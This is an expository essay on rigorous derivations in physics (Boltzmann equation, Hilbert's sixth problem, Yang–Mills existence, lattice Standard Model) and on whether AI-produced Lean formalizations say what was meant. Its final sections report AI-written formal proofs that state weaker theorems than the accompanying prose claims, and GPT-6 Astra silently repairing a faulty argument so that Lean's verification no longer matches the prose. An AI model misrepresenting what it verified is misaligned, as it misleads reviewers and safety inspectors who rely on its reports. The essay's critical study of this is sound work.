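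In *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain the restriction. Lanford's method ignores the large cancellation between gains and losses in the Boltzmann equation. Roughly speaking, it treats *f* as if it grew at the rate *f*², which doesn't rule out *f* soon becoming infinite. The gas itself also presents a difficulty, since numerical and informal arguments suggest that after about one collision time, chains of collisions link a large share of the balls into a single cluster.

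### The long-time proof

For fifty years, mathematicians could extend the derivation past Lanford's time only in special cases, such as a gas very close to equilibrium or one expanding into empty space. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2024) removed the restriction for a gas in open space.

They divide time into short steps. After each step they split the balls' joint distribution into an independent part and a correlated part. The independent part closely follows the Boltzmann equation, so they can replace it with the equation's solution and stop tracking its history. They trace only the correlated part further back, to the beginning if necessary.

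Each traced history is a graph, with collisions as nodes and the paths of balls as links. When balls with a shared past meet, the graph gains a loop. The number of graphs with *m* collisions and *r* loops is at most about

*C*^*m* |log ε|^(*Cr*),

where *C* is a constant. Each loop also requires a ball to hit a tiny target, which multiplies the probability by a factor like ε^γ for some small positive γ. As ε shrinks, any positive power of ε eventually outweighs any power of |log ε|, and the short time steps take care of the factor *C*^*m*. The correlated part therefore vanishes in the limit.

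The hard part is showing that the gain grows with the number of loops, because one coincidence can cause several loops, as when three balls that happen to be close together bounce off one another many times. Much of the nearly 200-page paper describes an algorithm for cutting the graphs into pieces of one or two collisions, in an order that makes it possible to count the gains.

In 2025 the three mathematicians extended the proof to a periodic box, in which a ball that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, a tribute to Deng's Fields Medal, describes why this is harder. In open space the balls spread out and eventually stop colliding, but in a box they become more and more likely to meet again. The results for the box consist of three theorems:

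- In the kinetic limit, the distribution of the balls approaches the solution of the Boltzmann equation for as long as that solution exists and stays suitably bounded.
- If the collision rate also goes to infinity and the gas starts close to a uniform state of rest, its slow motions approach the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, together with an equation for heat.
- If the collision rate goes to infinity and the velocities start close to a bell curve at every point, the gas approaches the compressible Euler equations.

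The starting positions and velocities have to be random. One draws them independently for each ball from the same smooth density, in which high speeds are very rare, and discards any arrangement in which balls overlap.

The condition on the Boltzmann equation is serious. DiPerna and Lions proved in 1989 that generalized solutions exist for all time, but nobody knows whether they are unique. Well-behaved solutions for all time are known only in special cases, such as near equilibrium. The theorems about fluids also require the fluid's motion to stay smooth, which excludes shock waves. After the singularities of 2026, nobody can assume smoothness for Navier–Stokes either.

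The order of the limits also matters. The share of space that the balls fill is about αε, which goes to zero if ε shrinks first and to infinity if α grows first. In the theorems, either ε goes to zero first or α grows extremely slowly as ε shrinks.

### An irreversible law from reversible ones

The Boltzmann equation implies that the entropy of the gas, −∫∫ *f* log *f* d*x* d*v*, never falls. In 1876 the physicist Josef Loschmidt objected that this could not follow from Newton's laws, which are the same forwards and backwards in time. If a gas spread from one corner through a whole box and someone then reversed the velocity of every ball, the gas would return to the corner under Newton's laws, and its entropy would fall.

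The reversed state violates the theorem's hypothesis about the starting data, although its density *f* looks unremarkable. When two balls collide, their velocities become correlated. This hardly matters as long as time runs forwards, because the balls move apart and rarely meet again. But reversing the velocities turns them into balls that are about to collide, and Boltzmann assumed that the velocities of such pairs are independent.

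Such states are also extremely sensitive to small errors. A molecule in room air travels about 140 times its own diameter between collisions, and an error in its position grows a few hundredfold with each collision. If someone reversed the velocities of all the molecules with their positions accurate to a billionth of a diameter, the molecules would stop retracing their earlier collisions after about four collisions each.

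The direction of time therefore comes from an assumption about the starting conditions, not from the laws of motion. The guarantee also covers only nearly all starting states. The exceptions are harmless for air that nobody has prepared molecule by molecule, but a safety proof that has to cover every permitted state would need another argument to exclude them.

### A room full of air

The theorems can be compared with a real case. Take a periodic box one metre wide that contains 2.5 × 10²⁵ balls with a diameter ε of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an air molecule. The collision rate is then

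α = *N*ε² = 2.5 × 10²⁵ × 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 4 × 10⁶.

The 2025 theorems allow the collision rate to grow as ε shrinks, but no faster than a constant times √(log|log ε|). In the room, log ε is −21.6, which makes √(log|log ε|) about 1.75. The room's collision rate is four million, far above the rate of about two that the condition allows.

This is only an indication, since the theorem doesn't specify the constant. But it is hard to see how a reasonable constant could close such a gap, and smaller molecules would scarcely help. The diameter would have to be about 10⁻³⁵¹⁹ metres to raise the square root from 1.75 to 3. Deng and colleagues think a faster rate is possible. In the 2024 theorem, the time the proof covers can grow like log|log ε|, and they suggest that |log ε| might be achievable. Even that would be only about 22 for this room.

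The size of the error is also unknown. According to the 2024 theorem, the true joint density of a group of up to |log ε| balls differs from the independent one by at most ε^θ, summed over all states, where θ is an unspecified positive constant. If θ were 1, roughly what Deng and colleagues expect for a single ball, the bound for this room would be less than a billionth. If θ were 0.01, the bound would be 0.8, while two distributions that don't overlap at all differ by 2. The theorem also applies only when ε is "small enough", without giving a threshold.

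The derivation therefore holds in a limit and gives no usable error bound for this room. Even with a better bound, hard spheres would still differ from air. Nitrogen and oxygen molecules store energy by rotating, which these balls can't do. Sound would therefore travel at about 374 metres per second through a gas of hard spheres with the pressure and density of air, compared with 343 in air itself.

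### Whether the sixth problem is solved

Deng and colleagues wrote that their work completes the part of Hilbert's sixth problem about fluid equations "in the case of a rarefied, hard sphere gas". A month after the 2025 results appeared, the philosopher Shan Gao replied in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) that the problem remains open. Gao objected that the particles fill a vanishing share of the space, so the derivation can't cover dense fluids, and that molecular chaos breaks down when particles are crowded together.

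Gao is right about liquids. Water molecules take up more than a third of the water's volume and are always interacting with their neighbours, so the Boltzmann equation doesn't describe them. An engineer who applies Navier–Stokes to a water pipe can't rely on a derivation of this kind.

But Gao also argues that a true fluid must be dense, and that the derived equations describe only a rescaled gas. Air is a counterexample, since its molecules fill less than a thousandth of a room and it obeys the Navier–Stokes equations very well. The charge that the proof is circular because it uses a dilute-gas equation to derive the laws of dense fluids also seems mistaken. The theorems keep αε close to zero throughout, so they never apply the Boltzmann equation to a dense fluid.

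For liquids, mathematicians would need a route that avoids the Boltzmann equation. The Italian mathematics site MaddMaths divides Hilbert's question into two programmes. Grad's goes from Newton's laws to the Boltzmann equation, while Charles Morrey's goes from Newton's laws straight to the fluid equations. Kenig notes that progress on Morrey's programme has so far depended on additional assumptions, such as artificial random forces on the particles. Bodineau and colleagues describe the direct limit at ordinary densities as "far from being understood".

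An older doubt concerns the step from the Boltzmann equation to fluids. The usual method expands the solution in powers of the mean free path. The first term gives the Euler equations and the next gives Navier–Stokes, but the later terms are singular, so cutting the series off has no rigorous meaning. Gorban wrote in 2018 that the proper reduction was "not yet solved" and might need new equations between Boltzmann and Navier–Stokes. He reports that the mathematician Marshall Slemrod thinks the step from Boltzmann to Euler fails in the most interesting cases. Slemrod proposed replacing the Euler equations with Korteweg's, in which the internal forces also depend on how steeply the density changes.

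The 2025 theorems don't settle this, because their second step uses earlier results for smooth flows. In a strong shock wave, the density of a gas jumps within a few mean free paths. A molecule collides only a few times while crossing the shock, which isn't enough to restore the bell curve, so the argument for the Euler equations fails there. Slemrod could therefore be right about such flows even if the new proofs are correct.

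Mathematicians have rigorously derived continuum laws from atoms for at least one system, but they are still far from doing so for the fluids people pump and fly through. Whether they have done what Hilbert wanted depends on which of these he had in mind.

### Other forces, and measured accuracy

*Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) extends the derivation from hard spheres to particles that repel each other smoothly within a distance ε. This is harder because there is no known limit on how often a few such particles can collide within a short time, and because three or more can interact at once. The proof treats a long, tangled series of collisions as a single event and tracks only its beginning and end, because the rare coincidence that starts the series already makes it improbable enough.

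In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a related result that also allows particles to attract each other, as real molecules do. According to Deng, Jiang and Wu, the result covers any fixed number of particles in three dimensions but gives no rate at which the error shrinks. Forces between real molecules also fade gradually with distance instead of stopping at a fixed range, a case that Bodineau and colleagues still considered fully open in early 2026. The OpenAI result was part of a large release of mathematical results, which took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

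Since none of these theorems provides an error bound for actual air, engineers rely on measurements of how accurate the equations are. As a rule of thumb, they trust the ordinary fluid equations when the Knudsen number, which is the mean free path divided by the size of the object, is below about 0.01. In a room one metre wide, it is about 0.00000006. At an altitude of 100 kilometres, the mean free path is around ten centimetres, so the Knudsen number for a spacecraft a few metres long exceeds 0.01, and engineers simulate molecular collisions instead.

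The limit of 0.01 comes from comparing predictions with experiments and finer simulations. A safety proof that uses the fluid equations therefore has to include their accuracy as an assumption. The assumption might be that the computed drag on a given shape is within 3 per cent of the true value over a given range of speeds. Wind-tunnel tests can support such an assumption for the shapes and speeds tested.

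## Axioms for quantum field theory and the claim that the basic laws are complete

A world model would not need idealized gases or measured friction if it could start from the most basic laws of physics. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants to use mathematical proof to make AI safe, wrote in a 2024 online discussion that we have "a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics". He was answering the objection that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of rules.

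Omohundro relied on the physicist Sean Carroll's paper *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Carroll argues that two theories together account for everything people ordinarily encounter: the Standard Model, a quantum theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, and Einstein's general relativity, which describes gravity.

"Complete" could mean that these laws correctly predict every everyday experiment, that mathematicians have defined them without gaps, or that someone can compute their consequences. Carroll argues only for the first. A safety proof also needs the laws to be defined, because a proof assistant can't reason about an undefined theory, and it needs consequences that someone can compute in practice.

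### Why an unknown force would already have shown up

Carroll limits the claim to particle energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts and to gravity much weaker than near a black hole. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so chemistry, biology and engineering fall well within these limits. He claims only that "one particular level in one limited regime is now understood", not that physics is nearly finished.

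The argument uses a feature of quantum field theory called crossing. If an unknown particle could push noticeably on electrons, the same interaction would allow an electron and its antiparticle to annihilate and produce that particle, at a rate physicists can compute from the strength of the push. Physicists have collided electrons with their antiparticles at energies up to 2 × 10¹¹ electronvolts and can account for what came out. Any particle they have missed must therefore be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly connected to ordinary matter to affect a table or a brain.

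Another participant in the discussion objected that cosmic rays often exceed Carroll's limit. Omohundro replied that most carry between 10⁶ and 10⁹ electronvolts, although in 1991 a detector recorded one with 3.2 × 10²⁰, about 50 joules. Such a particle may do something unknown when it hits the upper atmosphere, but the particles that reach the ground are mostly electrons, photons and muons, which the Standard Model describes well. Carroll's claim seems well supported as a claim about prediction.

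### Predictions from a series that doesn't add up

Physicists made these predictions without a mathematical definition of the theory. They usually compute a probability as a series in powers of the strength of the force. For electromagnetism the strength is about 1/137, so the terms shrink quickly. The computed magnetism of the electron agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion.

Yet the full series almost certainly has no sum. Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that if it converged for a small positive strength, it would also converge for a small negative one. Like charges would then attract each other, and empty space could lower its energy without limit by producing electrons and their antiparticles and sorting them into separate clumps. No sensible answer exists for a negative strength, so the series can't converge for a positive one. Physicists have computed the first five terms,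 and the terms probably don't start to grow until somewhere past the hundredth.

A theorem by Rudolf Haag raises another difficulty. The usual calculation treats interacting particles as free ones with a disturbance added, and uses the same space of possible states for both. Haag showed that this works only if the particles don't interact. D'Ariano (2018), in *The solution of the Sixth Hilbert Problem*, complains that practitioners dismiss the theorem and that most textbooks don't mention it. Practitioners can ignore the theorem because it doesn't apply when there is a smallest permitted distance, and they calculate with such a limit and remove it only at the end.

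### Three sets of axioms

In the 1950s the physicist Arthur Wightman set out what a well-defined quantum field theory would have to satisfy. In plain terms, his axioms are:

- Shifts, rotations and changes of velocity turn one observer's description of a state into another's without changing any probability.
- No observer ever finds a negative energy, and exactly one state, the vacuum, looks the same to all observers.
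- Averaging a field over a small region of spacetime gives an operator, a rule that turns one state into another. At a single point the field would fluctuate infinitely.
- If no light signal can connect two regions, the order in which one applies their fields makes no difference, except for a change of sign in the case of matter particles.
- Applying the fields repeatedly to the vacuum produces every state, to any desired accuracy.

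Rudolf Haag and Daniel Kastler chose different primitives in 1964. Their axioms assign to each bounded region of spacetime the collection of quantities that someone could measure inside it. A larger region has all the quantities of the smaller ones it contains, and measurements in two regions that no signal can connect don't disturb each other. The axioms don't mention fields, which is an advantage because different fields can describe the same measurements.

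The axioms that Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader published in 1973 are the most useful for constructing examples. They make time imaginary, which turns it into a fourth direction of space and the quantum field into a random one, something like the height of a choppy sea. Mathematicians can then use probability theory. The averages of this random field must have the symmetries of four-dimensional space and satisfy a condition called reflection positivity. If a quantity depends only on the field at positive times, the average of that quantity multiplied by its mirror image at negative times must never be negative. This is required because the average becomes a probability in the quantum theory. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that a random field that meets all their conditions yields a theory that satisfies Wightman's axioms.

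A single weight on a quantum spring shows how the condition works. In imaginary time its position *x* is random, and the average of *x*(*s*)*x*(*t*) is proportional to e^(−ω|*s* − *t*|), where ω is the frequency of the spring. Let *F* be *c*₁*x*(*t*₁) + *c*₂*x*(*t*₂). The mirror image uses the times −*t*₁ and −*t*₂, so the gaps between mirrored and original times are 2*t*₁, *t*₁ + *t*₂ and 2*t*₂. Apart from a positive constant, the average of the product is

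*c*₁²e^(−2ω*t*₁) + 2*c*₁*c*₂e^(−ω(*t*₁ + *t*₂)) + *c*₂²e^(−2ω*t*₂) = (*c*₁e^(−ω*t*₁) + *c*₂e^(−ω*t*₂))²,

which is never negative. Now suppose that the average were e^(−(*s* − *t*)²) instead, which is perfectly possible for a random quantity. With *t*₁ = 0.5, *t*₂ = 1, *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = −5, the same calculation gives −0.23. No quantum theory corresponds to this random quantity. These axioms therefore exclude a good deal, unlike the general laws of motion, which allowed a parked car to fly.

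D'Ariano objects that the Wightman and Haag–Kastler axioms take the concepts of particle, mass, space and time from older physics, and that they treat spacetime as a fixed background although general relativity does not. He prefers axioms about information that contain no physical terms. So far these have produced the equations for free electrons and free light, but not for interactions.

### Theories that satisfy the axioms

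To show that a theory satisfies the axioms, one has to construct a structure in which they all hold, as Hilbert did for geometry using pairs of numbers. A free field, whose particles don't affect each other, satisfies the axioms in any number of dimensions. The difficulty is finding a theory with interacting particles that also satisfies them.

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others constructed a quantum field theory called φ⁴, in which particles of a single kind scatter off each other, first in two dimensions (one of space and one of time) and then in three. Mathematicians also constructed theories in which matter particles interact by exchanging another kind of particle. Construction is harder in more dimensions because fields fluctuate more at short distances. As the smallest distance *a* shrinks, the typical squared fluctuation grows like log(1/*a*) in two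 dimensions, 1/*a* in three and 1/*a*² in four.

Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that the usual construction of φ⁴ in four dimensions gives only a free field. Roughly speaking, the particles' paths in imaginary time are random walks, and in four or more dimensions two random walks almost always miss each other. *Formalization of QFT?*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, concludes from this and from fifty years of attempts at more realistic theories that "new, very different ideas are surely needed."

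### Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions

The more realistic theories are versions of one that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954. Electromagnetism is the simplest version, and more complicated ones describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. In the version for the strong force, the particles that carry the force, called gluons, also act on each other. This force gets weaker at short distances, so there was reason to hope that Yang–Mills theory would avoid the problem with φ⁴.

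In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. The written proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, 2026), and there is also a version in Lean.

A free field also satisfies the axioms, so an existence proof for Yang–Mills has to show more than that the axioms hold. *SU(2) Yang-Mills* (2026), a separate work on the problem, lists some of the steps in a proof that starts from a grid. Such a proof must show that the averages approach limits as the grid becomes finer, that these limits satisfy reflection positivity and the other axioms, and that the resulting theory has the short-distance behaviour of Yang–Mills. Five physicists under the Nobel laureate David Gross reviewed OpenAI's proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills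 Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to identify the theory as Yang–Mills, but that the submission passed their stronger tests.

OpenAI's results go beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains only the carriers of the force. According to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, they also concern quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that includes quarks, and "completions of the Standard Model". A completion is a larger theory that reduces to the Standard Model at low energies. One is probably necessary, because some of the Standard Model's forces get stronger at shorter distances, and most physicists doubt that the model makes sense by itself at every scale. The reviewers had not assessed this further material when they released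 it on 25 November.

The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) notes in *Yang-Mills Exists* that proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory is only the first step in one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The other step is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, a minimum energy above zero for every state other than the vacuum. For the weight on a spring, ω is this gap in suitable units, and it sets how fast the correlation fades in imaginary time. In simulations, the lightest state of pure Yang–Mills theory for the strong force has nearly twice the mass of a proton, even though the theory's equations seem to describe massless particles.

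The prize was still unclaimed on 1 December, according to *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026). Since May 2026, a Lean library called *lgt* has contained a proof of a mass gap on a grid, but the proof only applies when the force is strong, which corresponds to a coarse grid. The force's strength has to go to zero as the grid becomes finer, so the proof stops applying.

None of this held up experiments. Physicists have used quantum chromodynamics since 1973 and know from it that only about 1 per cent of a proton's mass comes from the masses of its quarks, and the rest from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside. 4gravitons explains that well-tested approximations and simulations were good enough, and that few people thought the existence problem urgent.

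### Putting the Standard Model on a grid

Lattice gauge theory, which Kenneth Wilson introduced in 1974, replaces spacetime with a grid. Each link between neighbouring points carries a matrix that describes the force field along it. If the grid is finite, every prediction is a ratio of ordinary integrals over many variables, so the theory is well defined. Physicists estimate these integrals for the strong force by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw random settings of the links, favouring likelier ones, and average the results. This gives the mass of the proton to within a few per cent.

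The weak force is more difficult because it acts only on left-handed particles. For a massless particle, this means that its spin points against its direction of motion. On a grid with spacing *a*, the slope of a field ψ becomes a difference between neighbours,

[ψ(*x* + *a*) − ψ(*x* − *a*)]/2*a*.

For a wave e^(i*px*), this is i sin(*pa*)/*a* times the wave. A massless particle has low energy where that factor is close to zero. The factor is zero at *p* = 0, as it should be, but also at *p* = π/*a*. That wave changes sign from each point to the next, so its values two points apart are equal and their difference is zero. The grid therefore contains a second particle that isn't in the original theory. In four dimensions there are 2⁴ = 16 particles instead of one, half of them left-handed and half right-handed. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that, under modest assumptions,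 no grid can avoid this doubling problem.

Wilson's remedy was to add a term proportional to [1 − cos(*pa*)]/*a*. This is zero at *p* = 0 and 2/*a* at *p* = π/*a*, so the unwanted particles become too heavy to matter. The term also mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. That is tolerable for the strong force, which treats the two alike, but it breaks the symmetry on which the weak force is based.

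For this reason the Standard Model had no complete definition even on a grid. Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, writes that experiments have confirmed the model across eighteen orders of magnitude in energy, yet physicists still "don't even know what the theory is". When Omohundro called our understanding of the basic laws complete and formal, nobody could have formalized them in a proof assistant.

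Craig starts from a known rule for matter particles on a grid, which exactly preserves a slightly altered form of handedness. Under this rule, which fields count as left-handed depends on the force field, so each setting of the links comes with an undetermined phase, a complex number of size 1. These phases have to be chosen so that they vary smoothly, depend very little on distant links and respect the symmetry of the forces. Martin Lüscher had done this in 1999 for electromagnetic-type forces.

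To extend this to the Standard Model, Craig fills in a smooth force field between the grid points and samples it on grids 3, 9, 27 and more times finer. Comparing each grid with the next gives a correction to the phase. The corrections have a finite sum because the charges of the particles balance. One charge, called hypercharge, illustrates this. In units of one-sixth, the fifteen particle states in each family have hypercharge 1 (six states), −4 (three), 2 (three), −3 (two) and 6 (one). The sum of the cubes is

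6 − 192 + 24 − 54 + 216 = 0.

Craig proposed the strategy, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the work on the proof. Craig calls the result a candidate definition "of principle, rather than practice". Nobody has yet shown that it satisfies reflection positivity, and the paper leaves open whether the theory has a limit as the spacing goes to zero.

Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, describes a simpler variant, which Hsu had proposed independently. It puts only the force field on the grid, fills in a smooth field between the points, and lets the matter particles move through continuous space, so the doubling problem never arises. This works for every theory whose charges balance in the required way. The integral has finitely many variables, each with a limited range, and a computer can evaluate the matter particles' contribution for any setting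 of the links, so in principle it can calculate predictions to any accuracy on a given grid.

In practice the usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, fails because it treats the contribution of each setting as a probability, while here the contributions are complex numbers that largely cancel. If they cancel to one-millionth of their typical size, about 10¹² samples are needed just to make the random error as small as the answer. Doubling the volume typically squares the cancellation factor, which raises the number of samples to about 10²⁴. Evaluating the integral directly takes even more computation. A tiny grid with four points in each direction has 1,024 links, each with 12 variables for the Standard Model, so trying every combination of ten values per variable would take 10¹²²⁸⁸ evaluations. Witten says only that known methods may be impracticably slow, which leaves room for better ones.

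### Whether anyone could predict that water freezes

In the discussion that followed Omohundro's statement, one participant offered to bet that at least one everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. The participant argued that we wouldn't notice if turbulence or the behaviour of some material contradicted the Standard Model, because nobody can compute what the model implies about either. Small errors in Newton's theory of gravity also looked like noise until Einstein's theory explained them. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and get much of what they need from measurements. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure, or that it forms exotic kinds of ice.

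A participant who had worked on molecular simulations replied that a computer with unlimited power, given only the Standard Model, would correctly predict water's freezing point. The participant argued that the weak force causes certain radioactive decays, which don't matter for water, and that gravity between molecules is negligible. The strong force holds the nuclei together. Simulations of quarks and gluons had handled only about two protons or neutrons, while an oxygen nucleus has sixteen, but there is good reason to trust the approximations used for larger nuclei. That leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which interact through electromagnetism. Two very different measurements of the strength of electromagnetism agree to one part in 10⁸, and predictions for helium, with its two electrons, are accurate to about one part in a million.

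An unknown effect could in theory appear only when huge numbers of atoms come together, but almost any such effect would disturb something that physicists have measured even more precisely. For example, the charges of the electron and the proton cancel to one part in 10²¹. The same participant also answered the suspicion that researchers adjust their simulations until they get the known result. For decades, the standard method gave too small a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron) for semiconductors. The field knew this and still did not accept corrections invented to fix it.

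Although the reply seems right about the laws, the doubter seems right about what anyone can derive from them. Even one water molecule is too much for a direct calculation. Its ten electrons have thirty coordinates, so storing their quantum state with ten values per coordinate takes 10³⁰ numbers. Chemists therefore use approximations, whose results can differ greatly. In 2009 Soohaeng Yoo, Xiao Cheng Zeng and Sotiris Xantheas calculated that ice would melt at about 144 °C under one widely used approximation. In 2021 Pablo Piaggi and colleagues got about 39 °C from another, which researchers knew was better because they already knew that ice melts at 0 °C.

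The participants mostly agreed about safety proofs. The defender of the Standard Model conceded that the doubter was probably right about formal verification. Another participant pointed out that Carroll's claim could hold even if every large-scale phenomenon needed new approximations. Omohundro wanted to use the formal models engineers already have for each field, and to prove limits on behaviour from conserved quantities such as energy, rather than simulate a machine from its quarks up.

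The basic laws can still help with such a proof by justifying the assumption that no unknown force will open a lock or disturb a sensor at everyday energies. Omohundro also suggested using them to work out how much time and energy an adversary would need to get outside the range where the laws hold. But an engineer still needs a testing machine to find the strength of the steel in the lock.

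## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

Suppose an engineer has measured the steel in the lock, chosen the equations and written everything down for a proof assistant such as Lean. The software can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that either expresses what the engineer meant. A faithful formalization is a formal statement that means what its informal version was intended to mean. AI systems now write formal proofs faster than anyone can read them, so most of the remaining human work is judging whether the statements are faithful.

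### What the software checks

A file for Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, contains definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows by Lean's rules from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. If a statement has no proof yet, Lean checks only that it is well formed, for example that it doesn't add a number to a theorem.

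The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no cube is the sum of two cubes, no fourth power is the sum of two fourth powers, and so on. Buzzard's version for Lean is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false. Fermat was talking about positive numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

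Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon find the mistake. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, and some of Lean's conventions make them more likely. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's library assigns conventional values where an operation would normally be undefined. For example, any number divided by zero is 0, and 2 minus 3 is 0 in the natural numbers.

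Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen build an example on another of these conventions, that in Lean the least element of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. In their example, a text defines *n* as the least natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so *r* is undefined. But in Lean *n* is 0 and *r* is 1, so Lean accepts the proof.

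The kernel doesn't check names or comments either. For example, one theorem in the *lgt* library has "mass gap" in its name but covers only strong forces, and the formal text shows this only through an upper limit on one parameter.

### More proof than anyone can read

Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, but his computer ran out of memory. Compiling the code required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

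OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, in about 38 of the 290 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, and Buzzard has no particular reason to think that the papers are wrong. But a reader who assumes that a result with Lean code has had its main theorem checked would be mistaken about one time in eight.

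Even the right formal statement can be very hard to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, from which it imports over 250,000 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

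That is evidence that the definitions don't leave out any of the groups, but not that every definition is narrow enough. If a group were missing, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and nobody could prove it. A definition that is too broad would only make the claim easier to prove.

Buzzard suggests asking four questions about any Lean code: whether the statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the accepted axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies these questions to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the website's pages claimed more than the files prove.

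An obvious remedy is to have a second AI system compare the formal text with the original. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, and that other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users quickly disputed the results, as Hansen and colleagues recount. Meta claimed that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had a formal version, but Jack McCarthy, a user who went through them, could not find one without a fatal error. Models have improved since then, so this result may not apply to the best current ones. But in October a group of Lean experts was still "deeply concerned" about calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) think that a large effort would be enormously useful if done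 well and would probably do lasting damage if done badly.

### Five physicists and one theorem

The review of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof is the best-documented case of experts checking a formal statement. Gross and four other physicists, including Arthur Jaffe, compared the definitions and problem statements in the Lean text with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A computer could determine whether the proof was valid, but the hard question, Douglas and colleagues wrote, was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

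The physicists' stronger tests showed that OpenAI had constructed the right theory. OpenAI's own theorem, which the physicists called "a bit too weak", did not establish this. A theorem can therefore be true and fully checked without singling out the intended theory, and it takes a physicist to know what further conditions to require.

Informal statements can also miss their purpose. A perfect Lean translation of the Clay Institute's official text on the Navier–Stokes problem would have kept the outside force, which Howlett calls a "controversial loophole".

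### When the prose and the formal proof differ

People who rely on a formal proof mostly read the prose that comes with it. In the Navier–Stokes case, Hansen and colleagues found two places where the prose and the Lean text don't match.

The first concerns an equation on a doughnut-shaped surface. To bound *m* derivatives of the solution, the paper uses bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5. The paper breaks the input into waves with frequencies *k* and gets a sum of terms of size 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. There are roughly 2π|*k*| waves near frequency |*k*|, so the sum behaves like the sum of 1/*n*² over positive whole numbers *n*, which is finite. The Lean proof uses the fourth power instead of the third, which requires one more derivative. The second is a bound on the effect of pressure far from the vortex, where the Lean proof establishes a different inequality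 by a different argument.

Neither mismatch threatens the main result. The critics accept that the Lean proof shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the prose is wrong. They dispute that the Lean text verifies the prose. An AI system told to produce a proof that Lean accepts will keep revising until it has one, and it may repair or replace the original argument in the process. The critics demonstrated this with a deliberately faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

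For a mathematician, this is mainly a warning to keep refereeing the prose. It could matter more in a safety case, because an inspector decides from the prose whether the theorem applies to the machine. If the prose describes a bound for any load but the formal proof assumes an empty gripper, the inspector will approve something nobody has proved.

The same paper contains an impossibility theorem, which its authors summarize by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". The theorem extends the example of the missing least number to polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, in a number *n* and nine further unknowns. For each equation, let *N* be the least *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. If no such *n* exists, a text that uses *N* is about nothing, so a faithful translator should decline to translate it.

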